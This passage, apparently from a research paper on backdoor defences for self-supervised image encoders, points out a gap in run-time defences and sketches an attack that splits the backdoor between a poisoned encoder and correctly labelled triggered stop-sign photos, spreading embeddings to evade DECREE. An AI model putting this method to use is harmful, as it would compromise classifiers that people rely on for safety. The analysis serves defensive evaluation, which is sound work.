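The run-time tests can't catch a backdoor that was missed when checking the labels. If the encoder is clean and the backdoor comes from the labelled data, a linear probe on the frozen encoder can learn it without changing any embeddings. The suspect encoder and the trusted ones would still agree, and DEFUSE would still reconstruct the right image. The main evaluations of PoisonCAM, DECREE, MIMIC and the three run-time defences all put the backdoor in the encoder and leave the downstream labels clean.

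An end-to-end attacker could exploit this division. He could release an encoder in which the trigger hides whatever sign is in the picture but isn't linked to any class, then publish photographs of real stop signs with the trigger and the correct label. The classifier couldn't recognise the signs themselves, so it would have to learn that the trigger means "stop". Somebody checking the labels would find nothing wrong. DECREE might detect the encoder if all triggered pictures had similar embeddings, but the attacker could try to spread them out, as DRUPE does. SSL-OTA doesn't test this kind of attack, so the engineer can't use its results to judge the risk.
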